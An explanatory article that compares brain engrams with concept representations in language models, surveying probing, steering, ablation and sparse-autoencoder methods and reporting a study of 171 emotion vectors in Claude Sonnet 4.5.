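# Do language models form lasting internal representations of trust, danger, shame and betrayal?

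## What would an engram for a concept be in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of human writing to predict how a text continues. Much of that writing is about people who trust, warn, shame and betray each other, so a model needs to learn something about these things to predict it well. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, look for internal structures that correspond to concepts like trust, danger, shame and betrayal. They might find something like what neuroscientists call an engram, the lasting physical trace that an experience leaves in a brain and that a later cue can reactivate.

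One text is a line from a newspaper: "Union members called the deal a betrayal." Another is a scene in which Marta tells only her brother that she keeps her savings in a tin, and on Friday the tin and his room are both empty.

A model could handle much of the newspaper line with a stored record of the word "betrayal" and the words that often appear near it. Such a record wouldn't help with the scene, because "tin", "Friday" and "room" have no special connection with betrayal. Yet a reader knows what has happened, and a good language model will continue with Marta ringing her brother's number rather than shopping for a new tin. Something inside the model must produce that continuation. It could be a single structure for betrayal, which also becomes active when a general opens the city gates to the enemy or a business partner drains the account. It could also be a collection of narrower regularities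 about missing money, brothers and city gates, with nothing common to all of them. Only the single structure would be worth comparing with an engram.

### From tokens to activations

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model stores a fixed list of numbers, called a static embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and it starts by looking up the embedding of each token in the text. A token's embedding is the same in every text, so "bank" gets the same one in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about mortgages.

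This is the dictionary entry. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyses what a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, could do with nothing more. This "zero-layer" transformer looks up the embedding of the present token and turns it directly into a prediction of the next one. It has no access to earlier tokens, so the best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another. For example, it can predict "Obama" after "Barack". At "empty" in Marta's story, it would predict whatever usually follows that word.

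Real models have many layers between the lookup and the prediction (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes a score for that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and copies over a blend of information in those proportions. This is how something about the brother and the secret can reach the token "empty". The MLP works on each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), associates the MLP with transforming the information already there and with retrieving facts.

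Neither part overwrites what was there before. Each adds its result to a running list of numbers for the token, the residual stream. Write h⁰ for the static embedding, and aᵏ and mᵏ for what attention and the MLP add at layer k (the superscripts number the layers and are not powers). Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer L is

h^L = h⁰ + (a¹ + m¹) + (a² + m²) + … + (a^L + m^L)

The dictionary entry is the term h⁰. Anything the model computes about the token's place in this particular text must come from the other terms. The stream has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added by one layer stays available to later layers unless one of them actively deletes it.

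The most important distinction for the question of engrams is between weights and activations. The weights are the numbers fixed by training, which make up the embedding table and the matrices used by the heads and MLPs. They are the same in every conversation. The activations are the numbers that those weights produce from a particular text, at one token and one layer. For example, the residual stream at "empty" after layer 40 is an activation, and it changes if the text gives the brother an alibi.

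### The engram in the brain

Richard Semon, a zoologist who turned to the theory of memory, introduced the term in 1904, for what he described as "enduring though primarily latent modifications" that a stimulus leaves in living tissue. He declined to guess at the mechanism, which he thought a hopeless undertaking at the time. Josselyn and Tonegawa (2020), in *Memory engrams*, tell what happened next. The psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run a maze, cut away pieces of cortex of various sizes from various places, and tested whether the rats still knew the route. The amount of tissue mattered and the location did not. After more than thirty years Lashley called the engram "elusive". Josselyn and Tonegawa suspect the task, among other things: a rat that knows a maze well can solve it by several strategies, so damage in one place need not show. (The same problem arises when researchers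 remove a component from a language model and see no effect.)

The search revived when experimenters learned to mark individual cells. Recently active neurons switch on certain genes. In specially bred mice, those genes also produce a lasting label, so researchers can find the same cells days later. In the usual task, a mouse hears a tone or enters a chamber and gets a shock to its feet. Afterwards, it freezes when it hears the tone or enters the chamber again.

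Two experiments of this kind provide most of the evidence. Josselyn's group used a virus to make a small random set of cells in the mouse's amygdala more excitable before the training, which biased the memory towards those cells. After the group killed those cells, the mice no longer froze at the tone as they had before. They could still learn a new fear, and killing a similar number of other cells had no such effect. Tonegawa's group reactivated cells instead of killing them. They labelled the hippocampal cells that were active while a mouse received shocks in one chamber, using a protein that makes cells fire under blue light. The mouse then froze when they switched on the light in a different chamber, where nothing bad had happened to it.

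In Semon's account, an engram has four properties, which neuroscientists still use to judge candidates. It is a lasting change made by a specific experience. A cue can reactivate it, a process Semon named ecphory. Its content is specific, reflecting what happened at the time and predicting what the animal can later recall. Finally, it lies dormant between acts of recall, so it is the physical condition for a memory rather than a memory itself.

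### The four properties in a transformer

In a language model, persistence and dormancy are properties of the weights. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of memory in brains and language models, notes that ordinary use does not normally change a model's weights. Between conversations the weights are stored, unused and unchanged. The text acts as the cue, and reactivation happens in the activations. Nothing in the activations outlasts the conversation, so the next one starts from the same weights. Some systems do carry information between conversations, but they keep it in an external store, such as a file of notes, which the model has to process again like any other text.

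An engram for betrayal would be whatever in the weights makes a recognisable pattern of activation appear when the model reads that Marta finds the tin empty, and again when it reads about the general and the business partner.

Everything a model has learned, including how to use commas, persists in its weights and lies dormant there, so persistence and dormancy are not evidence of an engram for betrayal in particular. (In brains, the dormant engram is hard to observe.) Evidence for one in a model would have to show that the same pattern returns whenever betrayal is involved, and that the pattern is specific to betrayal and doesn't just track bad news. Barez and colleagues define a concept similarly, as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. Their example is again "bank", which could mean a river bank or a financial institution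 without the rest of the sentence, but the concept of a financial institution should stay recognisably the same wherever it appears.

They also require a structure in the activations to play a causal role before it counts as representing a concept. Strengthening or suppressing it should change the model's behaviour in the matching way. This test corresponds to killing engram cells or activating them with light, but it is far easier in a model, where an experimenter can alter any activation and run the same text again. Researchers mostly test directions in the space of activations this way, and they find these directions by comparing the activations for texts that involve the concept with those for texts that don't.

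In some amnesic mice, artificially activating the labelled cells brings the memory back, although the natural cue no longer does. Josselyn and Tonegawa call such engrams "silent". Similarly, if an experimenter pushes a model's activations along some direction and the model talks about treachery, this shows that the direction can produce such talk. Whether Marta's story activates the same direction without intervention has to be measured separately.

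### Where the analogy strains

A mouse's engram forms during a particular event. Any representation of betrayal in a language model forms through many small weight adjustments over a vast number of passages, so there is no single moment of encoding at which researchers could label the parts involved. Salehjahromi and colleagues state that language models have no lived episodic memory, and they advise comparing the questions researchers ask about the two systems rather than the systems' anatomy. General knowledge is arguably a closer biological parallel than a mouse's fear of a chamber. Theories of memory distinguish the rapid learning of single events from their slow integration into general knowledge, and researchers recording from the human medial temporal lobe have found neurons that respond to one particular concept across different pictures of it. If a model has an engram for betrayal,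 it is a trace of this general kind rather than a memory of an event.

*AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single weight matrix supports many concepts at once, with no obvious mapping from particular weights to particular memories. The difference from the brain is one of degree, since one neuron can also belong to several engrams, but in a transformer this sharing is normal rather than occasional.

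Kwon and colleagues tried to separate the traces anyway. They took four criteria from memory research, a set that leans more towards intervention than Semon's four properties, and applied them to trained weights. The trace of a concept should stay inert on other inputs (specificity) and reproduce the network's internal states for that concept (reactivation); adding it to a network should impart the concept (sufficiency), and taking it out should remove the concept (necessity). From these they derived a formula for each layer:

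W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

W is the layer's trained weight matrix. Σ⁺ summarises the inputs that reach the layer when the network processes examples of the concept, Σ⁻ does the same for everything else, and † marks a generalised matrix inverse. W⁺ is the part of the weights that acts mainly on inputs typical of the concept. In a small image classifier with ten classes, subtracting W⁺ for one class from the weights sharply lowered accuracy on that class and left accuracy on the others largely intact.

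So shared weights do not rule out a separable trace. But this result does not establish that a language model has one for betrayal. The images came with labels, so people had already decided what belonged to each concept. The formula also gives an answer for any grouping of the inputs, sensible or not, so only the removal test provides evidence that a trace is real. In practice, Kwon and colleagues also treat the network's starting weights as zero, so they isolate the part of the trained network that handles cats, for example, rather than the change that pictures of cats made during training. Semon used "engram" to mean that change.

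Recalling a memory can temporarily destabilise its engram in the brain and leave it altered, but running a language model on stories of betrayal, however many, does not change its weights.

(The "Engram" module that Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built at DeepSeek and Peking University is a different thing with the same name: a large table of stored embeddings for short sequences of tokens, closer to the dictionary than to the trace.)

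### Stable under what?

Fixed weights guarantee rather little. They mean that the same text will produce essentially the same activations tomorrow. Someone who says that a model's representation of betrayal "persists across interpretations" usually means more than this, and could mean any of several things:

- It survives changes of wording and format. Marta's story might come as a poem, a police report or a multiple-choice question, or in Portuguese.
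- It holds across contexts and across senses of the word. Betraying a friend and betraying a country should both activate it. "His voice betrayed his nerves" probably should not, and a structure that responds just as strongly there is following the word.
- It lasts through a conversation. If the brother reappears two hundred messages later, the pattern should still be recoverable, and should still stand for the same thing.
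- Different analysis tools find it. When two methods applied to one model disagree, at least part of what they report may come from the methods.
- Different models have it, including models of the same design whose training began from different random weights.
- It survives further training. Developers go on adjusting a model after it has learned to predict text, chiefly to turn it into an assistant, and at that stage the weights do change.

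Success on one of these is weak evidence for success on the others, and results can differ between them within a single set of experiments. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 models from six families, none yet trained to be an assistant. They placed about a thousand words in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept:" and the word) and in five others that brought out, for instance, the feelings the word evokes or a typical situation involving it. They then measured how far and in which direction each change of prompt moved the word's activation. The largest single direction accounted for between 7 and 15 per cent of the variance in this movement. It would have accounted for most of it if context shifted all concepts alike. Abstract words scattered more than concrete ones, so lasting representations of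 betrayal, shame and trust may be harder to find.

Hu and colleagues found much more consistency when they compared how different models arrange concepts relative to one another. Most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at matching depths, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. The researchers conclude that the constant thing about a concept is its relations to other concepts, and that the usual view of a concept as one fixed vector is too simple. That may be slightly overstated, since a word's activation can change in its own way from prompt to prompt and still keep a sizeable constant part, which many extraction methods aim to find. The study's prompts also name each concept, so the results apply more to the word "betrayal" than to the example of Marta and her tin.

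## How is a concept found inside a model, and which tests should it pass?

To isolate a concept such as betrayal, researchers usually collect many texts that involve it but otherwise differ, run the model on each one, and average the activations. The effects of details that vary between texts, such as a general or a business partner, mostly cancel out. The average still reflects anything else the texts have in common, such as being short stories in English, so the researchers subtract the average over similar texts about other concepts.

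### Difference of means

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied this recipe to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their company, Anthropic. They had the model write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, twelve for each emotion on each of 100 topics. Every emotion comes with the same topics, so the topics drop out in the subtraction. The researchers then recorded the residual stream for each story and averaged it over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Let m_c be the average over all stories about concept c, and let g be the grand mean, the average of m_c over all the concepts. The direction for c is

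v_c = m_c − g

One variant, used in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment* (2026), subtracts the mean of the other seven emotions in a set of eight. This gives the same direction as subtracting the mean of all eight, but the vector is 8/7 as long. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes another variant, which compares prompts that contain the concept with prompts that don't. The researcher then has to decide what "without betrayal" means, and a comparison with recipes will probably give a different direction from a comparison with stories about loyal friends.

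Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to illustrate the method. Suppose a model's average activation is (4, 2) on texts about betrayal, (0, 2) on texts about trust and (2, 5) on texts about danger. The mean of these three averages is (2, 3), and subtracting it from each gives the directions (2, −1) for betrayal, (−2, −1) for trust and (0, 2) for danger.

Betrayal and trust texts have the same second number, 2. The second number of the betrayal direction is −1 only because including danger raises the grand mean. Without danger, the grand mean would be (2, 2) and the betrayal direction would be (2, 0). A difference-of-means direction therefore describes how a concept differs from the other concepts the researcher chose to include.

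To score a new text with activation h, project it onto the direction:

score = (h − g) · v_c / |v_c|

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and |v_c| is the length of the direction. Suppose Marta's story has the activation (5, 2), and the story of the general who opens the city gates has (5, 5). Marta's story scores 7/√5, about 3.1, and the general's 4/√5, about 1.8. An average betrayal text scores about 2.2. Both stories have the same first number, so the gap comes entirely from the second. The general's story involves danger as well as betrayal, and danger lowers the betrayal score along this direction.

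### Removing what varies in neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced their scores, so they cleaned the directions. They ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. They kept enough components to account for half the variance and removed them from every emotion vector. If the columns of a matrix U are these components, the cleaned direction is

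v_c′ = (I − U Uᵀ) v_c

where I leaves a vector as it is and U Uᵀ picks out the part of it that lies along the neutral components.

In the example, suppose neutral text varies along the second axis. Then cleaning sets every second number to zero:

| Concept | Average activation | Direction | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal | (4, 2) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Trust | (0, 2) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |
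| Danger | (2, 5) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |

Cleaning improves the betrayal scores, because Marta's story and the general's now both score 3, but it also deletes danger. Neutral text might well vary along the danger axis for a good reason, since weather forecasts and instruction leaflets contain mild warnings and train timetables don't. Cleaning also changes the cosine similarity of trust and betrayal from −0.6 to −1, so whether the model appears to represent them as exact opposites depends on this step.

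Real models have many more dimensions, and complete deletion is unlikely. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the Anthropic procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without assistant training, and cleaning removed 18 per cent of the variance in the emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings also hold for the uncleaned vectors, but *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment* warns that cleaning may discard relevant information. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) cleaned directions for 23 emotions in the same way and tested them on 40 new stories per emotion. The correct emotion ranked 3.9th on average, compared with 12th by chance. This shows that the cleaned directions work, but not whether cleaning helped, because the test did not compare them with uncleaned directions. For concepts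 like danger, which come in mild everyday forms, it seems wise to examine both cleaned and uncleaned directions.

### Training a classifier

A probe can also learn its direction from labelled examples. The logistic probe computes the probability that a text with activation h involves betrayal as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and w is then used as the concept direction. Difference of means includes every difference between the two averages, whereas a logistic probe gives most weight to whatever best separates the individual examples. That can be an accident of how the examples were collected. If the betrayal stories happen to contain more dialogue, for example, the probe can separate them from the other stories by their quotation marks.

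A probe that works well on one kind of question can be much less accurate on others. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to detect hallucinated answers, meaning answers that a model has made up. On the kind of question used in training, a logistic probe at its best layer was right 92.8 per cent of the time, and the researchers' own method 91.6 per cent. When they applied the learned directions to a more general set of hallucinations, the logistic probe's accuracy fell to 71.0 per cent and their own method's to 82.0 per cent.

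Their method, the recursive feature machine, first fits a curved rather than a straight boundary, with a predictor f that judges a new activation by the labelled examples near it. For each example it then computes the gradient ∇f, the direction in which a small change in the activation would alter the prediction most. It combines the gradients of all n examples into one matrix:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

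The next round fits f again, using M to redefine "near" so that differences along influential directions count more. After several rounds, the leading eigenvector of M, the direction that most influences the predictions overall, is taken as the concept direction.

The team, from MIT and the University of California San Diego, used this method to locate 512 concepts in a study published in *Science* in February 2026. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the concepts fell into five classes: fears, kinds of expert, moods, favourite places and personas. For "conspiracy theorist", the researchers used 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. When they strengthened the resulting pattern in a model and asked it about the Blue Marble photograph of the Earth, it answered as a conspiracy theorist would.

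This is impressive engineering, but it makes the existence of a direction less informative. One of the 512 concepts was a fear of buttons. A model could presumably produce that direction by combining what it has learned about fear and about buttons, so we wouldn't expect it to have an engram for the combination. If a hundred examples are enough to find a direction for almost any describable concept, finding one for betrayal doesn't show that betrayal has a structure of its own.

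### Starting from the model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids choosing the concept in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a long list of features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = |h − ĥ|² + α R(z)

The first line, the encoder, turns the activation h into a list z of feature strengths, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder, in the second line, adds up the active features, each with its own direction (a column of W_dec), to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Training reduces the loss, which is the approximation error plus α times a penalty R for using too many features. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues limited the number of features through σ instead of the penalty, keeping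 only the 64 strongest of 16,384 features for each activation of GPT-2.

In the two-dimensional example, an SAE might learn one feature along each axis and represent the general's story as five parts of each. One of those features would be for danger, even though nobody had specified that concept in advance. The features have no names, so a person or another model has to read the texts that activate each one and propose a label. A second training run can also produce a partly different list of features.

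Attention heads offer another place to look. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, wanted heads that encode a concept alike in every prompt format. Their concepts were relations between words, such as opposites or cause and effect. They wrote 1,050 prompts, covering seven relations in three formats, and selected heads by representational similarity analysis (RSA):

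1. Record a head's output for every prompt, and compute the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs.
2. Make a second table that has 1 for each pair of prompts with the same concept and 0 for every other pair, ignoring format.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two tables. A high value means that the head's outputs group by concept.

The sum of the outputs of the K highest-scoring heads is the Concept Vector. For comparison, the researchers also built Function Vectors, which sum the outputs of the heads with the largest effect on the answer. To measure that effect, they spoiled the examples in a prompt so that the relation disappeared, and then put back one head's average output from intact prompts:

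effect = P(right answer, with the head's output put back) − P(right answer, without it)

In all four models tested, the two methods had no heads in common among their top five. So the components that encode a concept most consistently are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's behavior.

### Observing, removing and adding

Memory researchers face the same problem and have long combined several kinds of evidence to address it. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, name three: correlation (the process accompanies the memory), blockade (interrupting the process disrupts the memory) and mimicry (producing the process artificially produces the memory). Reviews differ on how many of these an engram needs. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* defines engram cells by observation alone, as cells that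 an experience activates and changes and that recall reactivates. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* also requires intervention, and calls a group of cells only an "ensemble" until researchers have both inhibited and reactivated it.

Observing a language model with probes can show that a pattern is recurrent and specific, but not that the model does anything with it, since a probe may pick up a by-product that no later layer uses.

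Blockade corresponds to ablation. To remove a direction v from an activation, an experimenter subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length one. Applied to Marta's story with the cleaned betrayal direction, this turns (5, 2) into (0, 2), which is exactly the average activation for trust. A model altered in this way might go on to describe the brother as dependable, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had merely lost the concept of betrayal. Setting the first number to its grand mean of 2 would be fairer. Even then, trust and betrayal lie on the same axis, so no ablation along that axis can remove one and spare the other.

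Ablating a structure can show that a model needs it for some task, provided that the ablation does less harm to other tasks. *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* reports such a comparison in mice. Inhibiting cells that had been active during a shock, or while the mouse froze, reduced freezing at recall, but inhibiting a similar share of cells tagged before the shock, or while the mouse was not freezing, did not. An ablation that changes nothing is as hard to interpret as Lashley's maze results.

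The counterpart of mimicry is steering, which adds the direction instead:

h′ = h + αv

with α setting the strength. As with the silent engrams in amnesic mice, success shows only that artificial activation is enough, and a large α can push activations to places where no actual text would put them. The controls that Ramirez and colleagues used in mice carry over well. One group of mice visited the chamber without getting a shock, which labelled about as many cells, and light on those cells produced no freezing. In a model, the equivalent is to steer with a random direction of the same length, and with the direction for some other concept. If these also make characters turn on each other, the effect has little to do with betrayal.

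### Could something simpler get the same score?

A probe can score well by learning the task itself instead of reading what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can only memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

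A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Ranking ELMo's layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also changed which looked better. The first layer scored slightly higher than the second on real parts of speech but was less selective, perhaps because the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer.

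A control has to rule out the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help it answer without reasoning if copied over. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For a betrayal probe, the shortcuts to control for would be topic, dialogue and a generally gloomy tone.

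Difference of means is less able to memorise examples, but it can still succeed for the wrong reason. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined directions that supposedly register whether a model is being tested, and found that they depend heavily on the wording of the prompts used to build them. The texts used for scoring were also a problem because the two groups differed in form, with synthetic multiple-choice questions in one and real user requests in the other. Directions with no information about testing reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

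Comparison with random directions can also show that a result is better than it looks. Hollowell ran the emotion vectors over 47,274 documents and checked which tokens activated them most. Numerals, punctuation, blank space and function words made up 51.5 per cent of these tokens, compared with 66.0 per cent for 200 random directions. Extreme values tend to fall on such tokens whatever the direction. The emotion vectors' advantage is real but modest, so the single strongest token is a poor guide to what a direction represents.

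Hollowell ran the whole extraction on static embeddings, which involve none of the model's layers, to test how much of the result comes from stored word meanings. The directions for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960 in the embeddings and 0.987 two-thirds of the way through the model. Finding that related emotions lie close together is therefore weak evidence for anything beyond stored word meanings. Arousal, the intensity of an emotion, did depend on the layers, since its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 in the later layer.

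Feature labels can be checked by applying the same method to an untrained model, whose weights are still random. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and others in which SAEs trained on such models still yielded features with plausible explanations, so a convincing label doesn't prove that the model has learned anything.

Finally, a direction should work on text unlike the examples that produced it. Hollowell recounts that Sofroniew and colleagues also built a logistic probe for a character's lasting emotional state, and that it failed this test. The natural passages it scored highest had little discernible emotional content, which the researchers attributed to overfitting: the probe had learned quirks of its training examples. The new text should also avoid words closely associated with the concept. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objects that earlier studies of emotion in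 language models signalled the emotion with explicit keywords, so what they found might respond only to words like "devastated". Under the Anthropic procedure, a story may not name its emotion. This helps, but a story about betrayal could still contain many words like "lies" and "secrets".

### When does a structure represent betrayal?

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

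Information has a standard measure. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about whether a text involves betrayal, and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. The information that the activations carry is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

A probe's expected error on new texts, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z that remains once h is known. A low expected error therefore means that h contains information about Z.

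*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that this condition is easy to meet. Processing a sentence can't add information about it, and under a mild assumption a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. The paper concludes, contrary to Hewitt and Liang, that researchers should use the best probe they can find, without artificial limits. That follows if the aim is to measure information. To find an engram, researchers need to test whether the model has put the information into a form that its later layers can readily use, and simple probes and control tasks still make sense for that.

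It is harder to show that the model uses a property. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers read it, so Harding requires an ablation to make every plausible probe less certain, not just the one the researcher trained. The ablation must also leave other information intact. In Harding's example, a model chooses between "waves" and "wave" in a sentence that begins "The man with the children". An intervention on whether the nouns are singular or plural might also damage the information about which noun is the subject, and then the researcher couldn't tell which loss had caused a wrong verb.

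Researchers use misrepresentation to explain why a model makes mistakes. Suppose a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an activation can mark a noun as a verb and later layers then use that incorrect label.

Two later works would drop this third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself, and that Harding's criteria lose generality by tying representation to a particular task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers misrepresentation redundant for its purposes and adds other requirements, including uniformity across domains. The point about tasks is relevant here, since an engram for betrayal ought to matter in more than one task. But errors are still worth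 testing, because they can separate betrayal from its usual signs. Marta's story could be changed so that the last line reveals that her brother took the savings to pay for her operation. Before that line, a structure for betrayal should be mistakenly active, and the model should predict that Marta will be furious. After it, that activity should fall even though the tin is still empty, while activity in a structure that only tracks missing money would not change.

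### Tests for a claimed engram

| Test | What the experimenter does | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Scores new, natural texts that never name the concept | Texts that involve the concept score higher |
| Specificity | Scores texts about related things, such as theft or bad luck | They score clearly lower |
| Baselines | Repeats the analysis with random labels, random directions, static embeddings and an untrained model | None of them does as well |
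| Removal | Ablates the structure | The model handles the concept worse and other matters about as well as before |
| Addition | Steers with the structure at moderate strength | Output shifts towards the concept, and a random direction of equal length has no such effect |
| Error | Uses stories that first mislead and then correct the reader | The structure and the output go wrong together and recover together |
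| Stability | Changes the wording, the length of the conversation, the analysis tool, the model or its training | The same structure appears and has the same effects |

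## What did the study of 171 emotion concepts find?

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues published a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which they extracted emotion vectors. They then tested whether the vectors respond to emotions that a text only implies, how long the response lasts, and whether changing it changes the model's behaviour.

The 205,200 stories are mostly about home or work, such as a neighbour wanting to put up a fence, a tenant receiving an eviction notice, or someone finding a spouse's secret savings account. To check that the stories conveyed the intended emotions, the researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions. They took most of their later measurements about two-thirds of the way through the model.

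The list of emotions includes "ashamed", "guilty" and "humiliated", and several words for fear. It doesn't include "betrayed" or "trusting". The nearest entries are "hurt" for "betrayed", and "safe" and "suspicious" for "trusting". So the study bears directly on shame and indirectly, through fear, on danger. For trust and betrayal, it mainly shows how a large model handles similar concepts.

### Emotions that the text doesn't name

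The researchers tested the vectors on a large collection of documents unrelated to the stories, and each vector responded most strongly to passages that illustrated its emotion. They also computed which output tokens each vector makes more likely. For the "guilty" vector, these include "guilt", "conscience", "shame" and "blamed", and for the "desperate" vector, they include "urgent" and "bankrupt".

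Vocabulary alone could explain both results. For a harder test, the researchers wrote twelve messages from imaginary users, each suggesting an emotion without naming it. One user has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. Another forgot a parent's birthday and went to a party. The researchers compared the vectors with the model's activation at the last token before its reply, and the vector for the intended emotion was generally a strong match. The "loving" vector was also active for all twelve messages, probably because the model was about to respond with sympathy.

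Messages about betrayal or violation activated several emotion vectors at once. The model may have no single structure for betrayal and instead represent it as a combination of surprise, anger and sadness. But a set of emotion vectors without one for betrayal would give a mixed reading even if the model had such a structure.

In another test, Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the number in a user's message, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", from a safe dose to a dangerous one. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Stored word meanings can't easily explain this, because a large number isn't frightening in itself and can even describe something healthy, such as walking 8,000 steps.

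In a variant of this prompt, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for more. The early layers show no systematic difference between the two doses where the numbers differ. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the larger dose, even while the model is still processing the user's message, and the difference peaks just before the reply. Nobody in the text is terrified, so the vector seems to be responding to the danger itself, which makes this the study's most useful result on danger.

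Later layers also take account of negation. At the emotion word, the early layers respond in much the same way whether or not someone feels the emotion, but in the late layers the response to the negated version falls almost to zero. The late layers can also retain earlier context. The researchers compared two messages from someone married for ten years, one saying that things have been "really hard" lately and the other "really good". Both continue with the same words about an anniversary party. The early layers respond to those words almost identically, but the late layers keep some of the difference in happiness, which becomes pronounced just before the reply.

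So the vectors pass much of the recognition test. By the later layers they reflect what a passage means in context, although the evidence comes from small sets of prompts that the researchers wrote themselves.

### The arrangement of the emotions

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence and arousal, and the model's vectors are arranged similarly. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of the 171 vectors and compared them with human ratings for the 45 emotions that appeared in both lists. The first component accounts for 26 per cent of the variance and correlates with valence ratings at r = 0.81. The second accounts for 15 per cent and correlates with arousal ratings at r = 0.66. The arrangement is fairly stable from the early-middle to the late layers.

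The researchers didn't find this surprising and expected that a simple embedding model might give similar results. Hollowell's finding that "afraid" and "scared" are already close together in Gemma's static embeddings supports that expectation.

Valence and arousal are also too coarse to identify a particular concept. Together they account for 41 per cent of the variance, so most of the differences between the vectors lie along other dimensions. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters, "ashamed" and "guilty" fell into a group of 32 that also contained "lonely", "jealous" and "nostalgic". An engram for shame would have to differ from all of these. By contrast, "suspicious", "paranoid" and "vigilant" formed their own cluster, which is weak evidence for a distinct representation of distrust.

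*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reports a mismatch between the findings and affective neuroscience. Emotions tend to have variable neural signatures in human brains, whereas the study identified one consistent representation for each emotion. Some of that consistency may come from the method, because averaging 1,200 stories about fear produces a single vector even if the model represents fear of a burglar and fear of an interview differently.

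### What persists from one token to the next

The emotion vectors represent whichever emotion is most relevant to the current text and to what the model is about to write. They don't persist as a person's emotions do. Someone who receives terrible news is still sad while reading a cheerful sentence a minute later.

Sofroniew and colleagues showed that the vector readings change from the user's emotion to the assistant's within a few tokens. They used eight messages that call for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as one from a user who has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure that they're nothing to worry about. The readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those just before the reply (r = 0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content much better (r = 0.87) than the readings at the end of the user's message did (r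 = 0.59).

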